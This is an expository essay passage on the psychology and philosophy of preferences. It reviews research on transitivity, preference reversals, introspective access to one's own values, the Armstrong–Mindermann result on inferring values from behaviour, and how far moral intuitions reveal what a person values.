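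Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, showed why circular majorities don't prove that anyone has circular preferences. In their example, a professor's student suggests two meeting places, and the professor picks the one closer to where she has just taught. Her order of preference is the alumni center, the library, the coffee shop on Mondays; the library, the coffee shop, the alumni center on Wednesdays; and the coffee shop, the alumni center, the library on Fridays. Her ranking is transitive on each day, but over several weeks she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time.

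They therefore tested whether a student's choices could come from a mixture of complete, transitive rankings, possibly a different one each time. If P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, any such mixture satisfies

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

This follows because whenever x ranks above y and y above z, x must also rank above z. For the professor, with the places in the order above, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly the limit. For Tversky's student, who chose a over d 45% of the time, the left side for a, d and e is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. That exceeds the limit, but the student made only 20 choices for each pair, so the excess could easily be due to chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together, only one of Tversky's eight students violated them significantly.

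They also reanalysed 107 datasets pooled from many people and found four significant violations, about what chance would produce. In their own experiment, 18 unscreened students made 20 choices for each pair of gambles in three sets. The 54 tests found two significant violations, also no more than expected by chance, but both came from the same student, who may really have had circular preferences. The test was strict enough to detect violations about 77% of the time in simulations.

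The test can still miss some circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a on half of all occasions, and has the reverse preferences on the other half. They choose each option in a pair half the time, so the inequality gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and they pass, although their preferences are never transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts their approach with analysing which answers a person gives together, as well as how often they give each one, while allowing for occasional mistakes.

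Researchers disagree about how to interpret later attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 paper, reports that recent studies did not reproduce his pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find that many people have circular majorities of the kind Tversky's theory predicts. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the professor also has circular majorities.

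Transitivity therefore holds up better than psychologists supposed for several decades, but this gives only limited help to someone looking for a utility function. The professor ranks places differently on Monday and Wednesday because the distances have changed. If we describe her options as long and short walks, she has a single, stable preference for short ones. The students' gambles, however, didn't change. A student whose ranking of the same five gambles varies from one minute to the next may have a transitive preference every time, but has no single utility function over them. Some of the variation may have come from the experiment, which didn't let students answer "neither". A student with a preferential gap between two gambles would have had to pick one, and might have picked differently the next time.

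### Constructed preferences and noisy ones

Slovic and other psychologists concluded that people often have no preference between unfamiliar options until someone asks for one, and then construct an answer from whatever the question makes prominent. The economist Charles Plott proposed instead that people have stable preferences, which they discover through practice and at first report with large errors. On his view, a person might have a utility function that the experiments are too crude to reveal.

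Random error alone doesn't explain the reversals. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, the students' choices and prices combined as follows:

| | Priced the P bet higher | Priced the $ bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Suppose each student had the same true preference in both tasks but sometimes gave the wrong answer, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Let p be the proportion of cases in which the P bet was truly preferred. Then the figures in the table should satisfy

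p(1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.085 + 0.459 − 0.425 − 0.031) ≈ 0.29.

But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no value of p fits. At the closest value, p = 0.5, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but one was about 14 times as common as the other.

A defender of stable preferences could object that errors in pricing needn't be equally likely in both directions. Nobody has a reason to ask more than 400 points for a bet whose top prize is 400, but a bet that might pay 1,600 could easily be overpriced. This could explain some of the imbalance, but it doesn't explain another of Lichtenstein and Slovic's findings. Across the 49 pairs in their second experiment, the size of the $ bet's prize relative to the P bet's affected which bet students priced higher, but had almost no effect on which they chose. The difference between the possible losses strongly affected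 their choices but not their prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and reducing it too little to allow for the odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

Experience does change people's answers. As Collins and James (2015) point out, reversals survived all of Grether and Plott's variations, but David Grether and James Cox later made them less common. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback, both in markets and outside them. After several rounds of an auction, people's bids mostly agreed with their choices, and the remaining reversals went about equally often in either direction, as Plott's view predicts. But people in an auction can see the market price, and later experiments found that bids tend to move towards the last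 price, whatever it was. Bidders may therefore have followed the price instead of discovering their own preferences.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec got a similar result in 2003 without a market. They asked business students whether they would buy various goods for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Later replications mostly found much weaker effects. In the original study, students with high and low numbers alike tended to offer more for the better of two similar products. People may thus have stable preferences about which of two wines is better but hardly any about what either is worth.

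Experimenters could test the two views by letting people play bets and see what they won, without showing them any prices. Some people would practise choosing between bets and others would practise pricing them, and then everyone would do both tasks. If both groups arrived at the same ranking, this would be evidence that they had discovered a preference they already had. If those who practised pricing came to favour $ bets and those who practised choosing came to favour P bets, the practice would have helped to create the preference. Both views could also be right about different preferences. People prefer a holiday to a broken leg without any practice, but practice might still help to create their preferences between bets.

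### Is there a value signal in the brain?

On the realist reading of utility, the numbers measure something in the agent, so neuroscientists might be able to find it. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded the activity of single neurons while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. They could work out a rate of exchange from a monkey's choices. For example, a monkey that chose one drop of grape juice about as often as three drops of apple juice valued the grape juice three times as much per drop.

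In the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, they found neurons whose activity followed these values. Some responded in proportion to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, so they would respond equally to one drop of grape juice and three of apple. Their activity didn't depend on which side of the screen the juice appeared on or which way the monkey had to look to choose it. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad later reported that neurons that responded to one juice responded the same way whichever other juice was available. This matters for transitivity because a monkey that values each juice independently of the alternative, and always picks the more valuable one, can't have circular preferences.

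Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that no part of the brain, including the orbitofrontal cortex, needs to contain such values. A more valuable option also attracts more attention and makes a particular action more likely, so neurons that respond to attention or to the likelihood of an action will seem to respond to value. An animal can also learn what to do in each situation, or compare options feature by feature as Tversky's employer does, without working out how much any option is worth. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory had already found that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex changes monkeys' choices, which is difficult to explain if activity there merely accompanies choices. But neurons can influence a choice without representing the options on a single scale.

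Even if Padoa-Schioppa is right, the student with the two bets may have no stable utility function. His brain might work out the value of the $ bet afresh each time, and get a higher value when he is setting a price than when he is choosing. A common scale in the brain explains how he can compare a bet with a sum of money at one moment. To show that he has a utility function, researchers would also have to find that his brain gives the same option the same value however they ask about it.

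### What people do when they see the conflict

People might have a utility function in a weaker sense if they treated every inconsistency as a mistake and corrected it. After their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only when the interviewer showed how they could lose points repeatedly, and two refused to change. One student said he used one model for choosing and another for pricing. He admitted that neither was really accurate, but thought they were good enough for betting.

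These figures probably overstate how many students thought they had made a mistake, since the interviewer pressed harder when anyone held out. People can also be led to defend choices they never made, as the next section describes, so what they agree to in an interview is not always what they thought beforehand.

None of the students who chose between college applicants had noticed that their preferences were circular, and a few firmly denied it. One student, who accepted transitivity, saw the record of his choices and said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the shortcut that leads to such circles, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose, even though it violates transitivity.

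Scope insensitivity seems easier to correct. People who see several sizes of a benefit side by side usually offer to pay more for the larger ones, though often not much more. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found in 1998 that most students who answered both versions of the disease problem gave consistent answers. Kahneman and Tversky had described people whose answers were inconsistent and who, after rereading both versions, still wanted to play safe when the question was about saving lives and to gamble when it was about deaths, though they also wanted their answers to agree.

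In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave students written arguments for and against the independence axiom, and most of those who had violated it in Allais's problem kept their original preferences. They could explain that a 1% chance of getting nothing seems much worse when you could have had a million dollars for certain. Some decision theorists agree with them and reject the axiom. If those theorists are right, the students' preferences are not mistaken, even though they don't maximize the expected value of any utility function over sums of money.

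Someone who does want to correct an inconsistency has to decide which answer to give up. The student who chose the P bet could lower his price for the $ bet from 550 points to 380, below the 400 he asked for the P bet. He could also keep both prices and say that he should have chosen the $ bet. Either change would make him consistent, but the two resulting utility functions would rank the bets in opposite orders.

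## How well does introspection reveal what a person values?

The student who chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet could ask himself which one he really wants. If he could find the answer by introspection, he would know which response to correct. How much he should trust that answer depends on what he is trying to report.

Suppose Ana burned the diaries unread. She says that the thought of opening them made her uneasy, that she burned them because she had promised to, and that she cares about keeping promises. She has reported a feeling, the cause of a choice, and a lasting value, and she could be right about some of these and wrong about others. She may have felt uneasy because she was afraid of what the diaries said about her. She may also care about promises in general but have burned these diaries mainly to keep them from her brother.

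### Present feelings

Many philosophers since Descartes have thought that people know their own present experience better than they know anything else. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2008 that people are often wrong about it. When his wife tells him that he seems angry about doing the dishes, he honestly looks for the anger, doesn't find it, and denies it. He thinks she is usually right, because she can read his face. Most people also think they see a large part of the scene in front of them clearly. But if they stare straight ahead and slowly move a playing card in from the side, they can't tell which card it is until it is close to the centre.

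One could reply that being angry involves a tendency to bang plates as well as a feeling, so Schwitzgebel may be wrong about his mood without being wrong about what he feels. Neither example casts much doubt on reports of strong, simple feelings, such as toothache. So Ana is probably right that she felt uneasy, but she can't tell from the feeling what she was uneasy about.

### Explaining one's own choices

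Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. On their account, people explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, as an onlooker would, and they are right when that cause happens to be the real one.

In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. A shopper who said her pair felt softer might still have reported the feeling accurately and been mistaken only about its cause. We would learn little from that mistake about what she values in stockings.

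In another of their studies, which has more to do with values, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version, and cold and intolerant in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version denied that disliking the teacher had affected these ratings, and said that his accent, appearance and mannerisms had made them like him less. One of these students could easily conclude that she dislikes foreign accents when she actually dislikes unkind teachers.

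Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some of the explanations people gave may have been partly right. For example, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, with "Tide" as the target answer. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, hardly any students mentioned the word pairs, and some said that their mothers used Tide. But on these figures, about half of the students who gave the target answer would have given it anyway, so a mother's choice of detergent may well explain some of their answers.

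Nisbett and Wilson's evidence that people rely on general theories comes partly from comparing them with people who could only guess. They gave 152 students an extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's filthy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that such comparisons are a poor test, and that participants may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. People who know why they did something may well agree with people who guess correctly, so agreement is informative only when both are wrong, as they were about the crib.

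It is more useful to ask whether people can describe their own choices better than an observer can. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) describe five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers compared these reports with models fitted to the choices. Suppose a tenant says that ten minutes off her commute is worth $100 a month to her. If she usually pays $80 a month for the shorter commute but refuses to pay $120, her choices support her report. The researchers found that people's reports were more accurate than the guesses of informed observers, which suggests that people know more about how they choose than an observer could work out.

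These findings are compatible with those about the stockings, because the tenant is reporting how much weight she gave to things she was thinking about, whereas the shoppers failed to notice an influence that none of them would have considered a reason. The ability to report those weights matters more for finding out what someone values than the ability to notice such influences. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that people report their thoughts more accurately when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards.

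### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and no more than 26% when every later claim to have noticed is counted. The researchers call this choice blindness.

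People explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. They must have invented some of their reasons, because they mentioned features that only the woman they had rejected had. Other reasons must have come from the original choice, as when someone looking at a solemn face said she had picked it for the smile.

Failing to notice a switch doesn't show that someone had no preference. A diner who forgets what she ordered may still have ordered what she wanted. These choices also took a few seconds and had no consequences. The invented reasons are more worrying because the listener couldn't tell them from real ones, and apparently the speaker couldn't either.

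The effect has held up well. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the experiment with 80 more people, who detected 27.5% of the switches. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that young people were no less susceptible when the choices were more relevant to them. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found a reverse effect, in which people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through the wrong action. This changed their later preferences. So people seem to judge whether they got what they wanted partly from their own movements.

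Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether people would do better with help. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, but after one of the three switches they left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next, and how the student knew that the decision was made, but never why the student had chosen a face. If the student began to generalize, she steered the conversation back to that choice. Students detected 80% of the switches after an interview and 33% without one.

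The interviewer knew when a switch had taken place, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked that she gave no hints about the faces. Another, simpler explanation for the improvement is that people who spend half an hour remembering a face are more likely to notice when someone produces a different one, whether or not they have discovered why they preferred it. The experiment therefore shows that people can recover much more of what they saw and did than they first report, but not that they can identify the causes of their choices. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, accept that one person's report may be flawed if we treat it as a complete and objective account of a mental process, but they deny that this discredits introspection.

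### When giving reasons changes the preference

Analysing the reasons for a preference can also change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a second study, 243 students judged college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course, and both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

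Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing the reasons for a preference draws attention to the wrong criteria. For example, it is easier to say that a jam is lumpy than to describe its flavour, so a student who has to give reasons may start to care about lumps. They also think that rating every attribute makes the options seem more alike.

But someone who disagrees with experts about jam isn't necessarily wrong about which jam she likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by asking people how satisfied they were with their own choices. People evaluated two types of poster and chose one to take home. Those who had thought about their reasons tended to choose a different type from the others, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

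Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that thinking about reasons might produce a better informed and less impulsive attitude than the one it replaces. This seems more likely when choosing a pension than when choosing a poster, since a poster's value depends mostly on how it looks to its owner. But asking the student with the two bets to explain himself may give him a new preference instead of revealing an old one, especially if, as Slovic and others think, people often construct their preferences when asked for them.

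### Lasting values

People might know their moral values better than their taste in faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* by asking 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. One statement was that governments ought to forbid mass surveillance of email as a way of fighting crime and terrorism. When people turned the page, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath, so that "forbid" became "permit" while the ratings stayed the same. The experimenter then asked them to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had said.

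Participants corrected slightly less than half of the reversed answers, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters, who read transcripts without knowing the original answers, agreed that 53% of participants had clearly argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to correct an answer if they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else.

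A rating on a survey is therefore weak evidence of a settled moral verdict. But somebody who accepts a reversal may still have stable values. She may care about both privacy and catching terrorists, find the balance difficult, and be able to argue sincerely for either side. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half of Sweden has no real opinions on its main moral controversies. They also didn't measure whether people kept their new positions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people in Argentina were less confident about reversed answers even when they hadn't noticed the reversal, so some trace of their original opinions seems to have survived. Unlike an earlier Swedish experiment, this one did not change how people intended to vote.

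The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks people have no direct access to their own judgments, decisions and desires, even when nobody is tricking them. In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), he explains his theory that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, but with extra evidence, such as their own inner speech and mental images.

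Part of his case comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Experimenters showed one such patient the word "walk" so that only the right half received it. The patient got up, and the left half, which controls speech, explained that he was going to get a Coke. As Peters summarizes the argument, the patient felt that he knew his own intention directly but was wrong, and since the same may be true of everyone, feeling that we have direct access to our intentions is no evidence that we do.

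Most people haven't had this surgery, so the example shows only that such mistakes are possible. Even if Carruthers's theory is true, people could know themselves fairly well, because an interpretation based on a lifetime of inner speech may be a good one. The tenant's advantage over an observer is compatible both with his theory and with direct access.

Richard Moran defended self-knowledge differently in 2001, pointing out that people often know their attitudes by making up their minds. If someone asks Ana whether she thinks it will rain, she considers the clouds, not her own psychology. If someone asks whether promises to the dead matter to her, she may think about what she owes her dead friend. Her answer commits her to a view, and she can give it with an authority that no observer has.

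But making a commitment doesn't guarantee that Ana will live by it. Schwitzgebel describes a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet is always a little surprised when a Black student says something clever. Schwitzgebel thinks an attitude of this kind consists of many dispositions to judge, feel and act, and the professor has only some of them. If lasting values are like this, Ana can't find out whether she has one just by making up her mind, because she also has to see what she does.

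### Three people at the lever

Reports are fallible, but people's values can't be inferred from their behaviour alone either. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that such inference requires further assumptions. The paper is about computer programs that try to learn what people want by watching them, but its argument applies to any observer.

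Imagine that three people always pull the lever to stop a train from hitting a child. Ruth wants less suffering and does whatever she ranks highest. Percy has the same utility function as Cal, so he wants more suffering, but he perversely does whatever he ranks lowest. Otto wants nothing at all and pulls levers by reflex. If leaving the lever alone causes 40 units of suffering and pulling it causes none, their values are as follows:

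| | Value of pulling the lever | Value of leaving it alone | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | −40 | Picks the highest value |
| Percy | 0 | 40 | Picks the lowest value |
| Otto | 0 | 0 | Acts by reflex |

We can suppose that they also behave alike in every other situation, because Percy's two peculiarities always cancel out and Otto has a suitable reflex for everything.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a person has a reward function R, which measures how good each act is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy π. The policy specifies what the person does in every situation. The observer knows π and wants to find a p and an R such that p(R) = π. For any planner p, there is an opposite planner −p, which treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Therefore

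(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

and the observer can't tell whether the person has p and R or −p and −R. This doesn't depend on Ruth's being rational. If she had all the biases that psychologists have discovered, someone with the opposite values and a reversed planner would still behave exactly as she does. In fact, every reward function is compatible with π, since the planner might ignore the function altogether, as Otto's does.

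If we assume that an agent maximizes a utility function, we can find one that fits whatever the agent does, as an earlier section described. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without this assumption, any behaviour fits every utility function. Watching a person for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

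When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Simplicity gives hardly any reason to choose between Ruth and Percy, though Percy seems more contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Percy's program needs to be at most slightly longer than Ruth's, because it can copy hers and add two minus signs. Ruth's needs to be at most slightly longer than Percy's for the same reason.

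Otto's description is also about as short as possible. We can work out a person's behaviour from any program that describes their goals and way of choosing, so such a program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Otto's description is that shortest program plus the statement that he has no goals. The program might even calculate which act minimizes suffering, but under this description Otto still wouldn't care about suffering.

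A correct description of a real person is probably longer than this. It would have to specify how much of a student's $56 offer for a cordless keyboard in the experiment came from wanting the keyboard and how much came from having a high social security number, and do the same for every other bias and choice. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, as they do about Allais's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture for these reasons that the correct description is longer, but they haven't proved it. Their results about simplicity also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct description is a single character, but they would have to know that description first.

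One could object that Percy is impossible. Donald Davidson argued that we can't interpret people as having beliefs and desires unless we assume they are largely rational. If wanting something involves a tendency to bring it about, then Percy doesn't want more suffering, whatever we write in the table. This seems a good reason to dismiss him, but it relies on a view about what desires are, not on observations of him, so it is the kind of further assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. It also doesn't tell us how much of an ordinary person's behaviour is a mistake.

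### Assumptions about error

A common assumption is that people usually choose what they prefer and make mistakes at random, with costly mistakes being rarer. In one version, the probability that someone chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

An observer might assume that if a man chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, the utility of tea is about 1 higher for him than that of coffee. On this assumption, the observer will conclude that Ruth, Percy and Otto all want less suffering. This would be wrong about Percy and Otto, but there are probably few people like them.

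The assumption causes more trouble when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a man throws away his cigarettes every morning and buys more every evening. If his mistakes are random, he must prefer smoking in the evening and not smoking in the morning. If we assume instead that people give too much weight to immediate pleasures, he wants to quit but gives in each evening. But his behaviour would also be the same if he enjoyed smoking and his family's disapproval made him feel guilty every morning.

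An observer might choose between these descriptions by giving more weight to choices people make calmly, with good information and plenty of time, or to choices they don't later regret. Armstrong and Mindermann call such principles normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. This agreement makes the problem less alarming in everyday life but doesn't show that the shared assumptions are correct.

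### Combining what people say with what they do

Asking the smoker whether he wants to quit doesn't avoid the theorem, because speaking is also behaviour. Percy does everything Ruth does, so he too would say he wants less suffering. People's statements about their values help us only if we assume that people are usually sincere and know something about their own values.

With that assumption, reports provide information that other behaviour doesn't. Suppose a man has given nothing to charity for ten years. An observer may conclude that he is indifferent to the poor, but the man explains that he thought his employer was deducting a donation from his salary every month. Given that belief, the same behaviour suggests different values. Reports can also cover things that nobody can choose. Ana may hope that people in a distant galaxy are happy, but she can't affect them, so she can only reveal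 this hope by telling someone.

Behaviour can correct reports in turn. The student who thinks she dislikes foreign accents could listen to a kind teacher with the same accent. If the accent doesn't irritate her then, she was probably wrong about what she disliked. Her report was still useful, because it suggested what to test.

Suppose another friend leaves Ana a box of letters to burn, and this time she reads them, although she still says that promises to the dead matter to her. If she is ashamed and asks someone else to burn the next box before she can open it, reading the letters was probably a lapse. If she shrugs and reads the next box too, she probably cares less about such promises than she thought. But she may be ashamed on some days and shrug on others, and explain herself differently each time. Asking her more questions and watching her for longer might then show only that her values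 don't determine how much a promise to the dead should count.

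## What do moral intuitions show about a person's values?

Although Ana can't say how much a promise to the dead should count, she feels sure about some cases. When she hears of a man who read his dead friend's diaries aloud at a party for a laugh, she judges at once that he did something wrong. Her judgment is a moral intuition, because it seems true to her and she hasn't inferred it from an argument. Philosophers use moral intuitions to test theories, and many would reject one that implied the man did nothing wrong. Ana might hope to use hers to find out what she values, but whether she can depends on what an intuition is.

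### Evidence of values, or part of them

Ana's intuition might be evidence of a moral truth that doesn't depend on her, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. Moral realists usually treat intuitions this way. On this view, her intuition is mistaken if the man did nothing wrong, even if everyone she knows agrees with her and she would never change her mind.

The intuition might instead be evidence of what Ana would endorse after careful reflection, in which case it is mistaken if she would give it up after reflecting. Her brother could have the opposite intuition, and neither would have to be mistaken, because each intuition is evidence about a different person. The next section covers whether reflection would lead to a definite verdict.

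Or the intuition might simply be part of what Ana values. In that case, she could still be wrong about the facts, for example if the friend had asked for a reading at the party. But once she has the facts right, she can't be mistaken in having the intuition, though it may conflict with other things she values.

Suppose Ana remembers her grandmother's stories about ghosts who punished people for betraying the dead, and suspects that the stories gave her the intuition. If she was treating the intuition as evidence of an independent truth, she should trust it less, since the stories would have had the same effect whether or not the man did wrong. If she was treating it as evidence of what she would endorse, whether she should trust it less depends on whether she would still endorse it knowing about the stories. If it is part of her values, its origin needn't matter, just as someone who loves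 opera because her parents played it really does love opera.

### How much one intuition shows

We can use probabilities to work out how strong a piece of evidence an intuition is. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.5 probability that, on reflection, she would value loyalty to the dead for its own sake. She thinks she would have an 0.8 chance of having her intuition about the party if she holds this value, and a 0.4 chance if she doesn't, because the ghost stories might have produced it anyway. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she holds the value, given the intuition, is

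(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

Suppose she also has the intuition that it would be wrong to sell a dead friend's letters. If this intuition has the same chances as the first, and they don't depend on whether she has the first, the probability that she holds the value rises from 0.67 to 0.8. But if her grandmother's stories would have produced both intuitions, she learns little from the second. Suppose that, given the first intuition, she has a 0.95 chance of having the second if she holds the value and a 0.9 chance if she doesn't. The probability then rises only to about 0.68.

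Similarly, if a thousand people share an intuition because they all grew up with the same stories, their agreement provides hardly more evidence than one person's intuition.

Ana can't measure these chances, so the exact results mean little. The calculation also makes sense only if intuitions are evidence. If her intuition is part of what she values, she can't have the intuition without the value, and the figure of 0.4 has no meaning.

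### Fitting a curve to intuitions

In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead compared moral philosophy to fitting a curve to noisy data. Suppose a student hangs different weights on a spring and measures its length each time. The results lie close to a straight line, but few lie exactly on it. If her measurements are often a millimetre or two out, the waves in a curve drawn through every point will mostly reproduce her errors, and the straight line will probably predict her next measurement better.

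Choosing a general moral principle is like fitting a curve to data points, where the points are our intuitions about cases. The more error we expect in those intuitions, the more we should rely on what we found plausible beforehand, and the less a single counterexample should worry us. A philosopher who thinks intuitions are almost never wrong should abandon any principle that conflicts with one.

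A smooth curve helps correct random errors, but not errors that all the points share. If the first centimetre of the student's ruler is missing, every length she records will be a centimetre too long, and so will every length on her line. Similarly, in a society that took slavery for granted, people's intuitions about slaves may have fitted together quite well.

Scientists fit a smooth curve to measurements of a spring's length under different weights because there is a true relation between the two. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why someone who doesn't believe in an independent moral truth should smooth out their intuitions in the same way. Such a person could do whatever seems reasonable in each case and draw a curve through every point. The objection that a slaveholder might have said the same assumes that a set of intuitions can be wrong, which the person who rejects moral realism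 still has to explain. One could also object that the curve would be too complicated, but simplicity matters in science because simple theories tend to be a better guide to the truth, and this person doesn't believe there is an independent moral truth to find.

Carlsmith begins his own answer by pointing out that moral intuitions can conflict. Many people find it wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, find it permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and see no morally important difference between the two. They may want to blame people who let the nearby child drown, not blame people who buy suits, and treat both groups alike. They can't do all three, so they have to give something up even if they don't care about being systematic.

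This argument applies only to outright contradictions. Someone with circular preferences can act on them, although they may lose money. Carlsmith finds the threat of a money pump less convincing than he used to. The person really has each preference in the circle, so removing one is a loss, and that loss may matter more to them than the money.

Circular preferences also cause problems when choosing between gambles. In an example of Carlsmith's, someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. They can choose between two coin tosses, one for an apple or a pear and the other for an orange or grapes. The first toss looks better if we compare the apple with the orange and the pear with the grapes, but the second looks better if we compare the grapes with the apple and the orange with the pear. Unless it matters which fruit goes with heads, the arguments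 for each toss seem equally good.

In *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, Makin (2012) rejects the comparison between moral intuitions and data. If someone says there is a raccoon in the house, we can ask how they know, and they may point to paw prints, which are evidence of the raccoon but not the reason it is there. If someone says it would be wrong to tell Jones a story, we ask why, and they may answer that it would hurt her feelings. That is what makes telling the story wrong, rather than evidence that it is wrong. Makin concludes that when a principle conflicts with a firm judgment about a case, we are generally right to reject the principle.

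This seems a fair description of how people justify moral claims to each other. But two people can agree that the story would hurt Jones and disagree about whether that makes it wrong to tell her. If each simply finds their own answer obvious, they are relying on intuitions again, and we can ask how reliable those intuitions are.

### Does the order of the questions matter?

Psychologists and philosophers have measured some of the errors with pairs of cases called trolley problems. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man in front of the boxcar. Most people think it is permissible to flip the switch but wrong to push the man.

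Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that people's answers depend on which case they see first. Of the professional philosophers who saw Switch first, 54% rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 73% of those who saw Push first. The figures for people outside universities were 53% and 68%. People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to judge flipping the switch more harshly, but approving of flipping the switch first has much less effect on how people judge pushing.

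The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. This would explain why pushing is worse, since the man's body stops the boxcar, while the person on the side track dies only as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 46% after seeing Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel suspects that some philosophers choose a principle to justify verdicts they already reached for other reasons.

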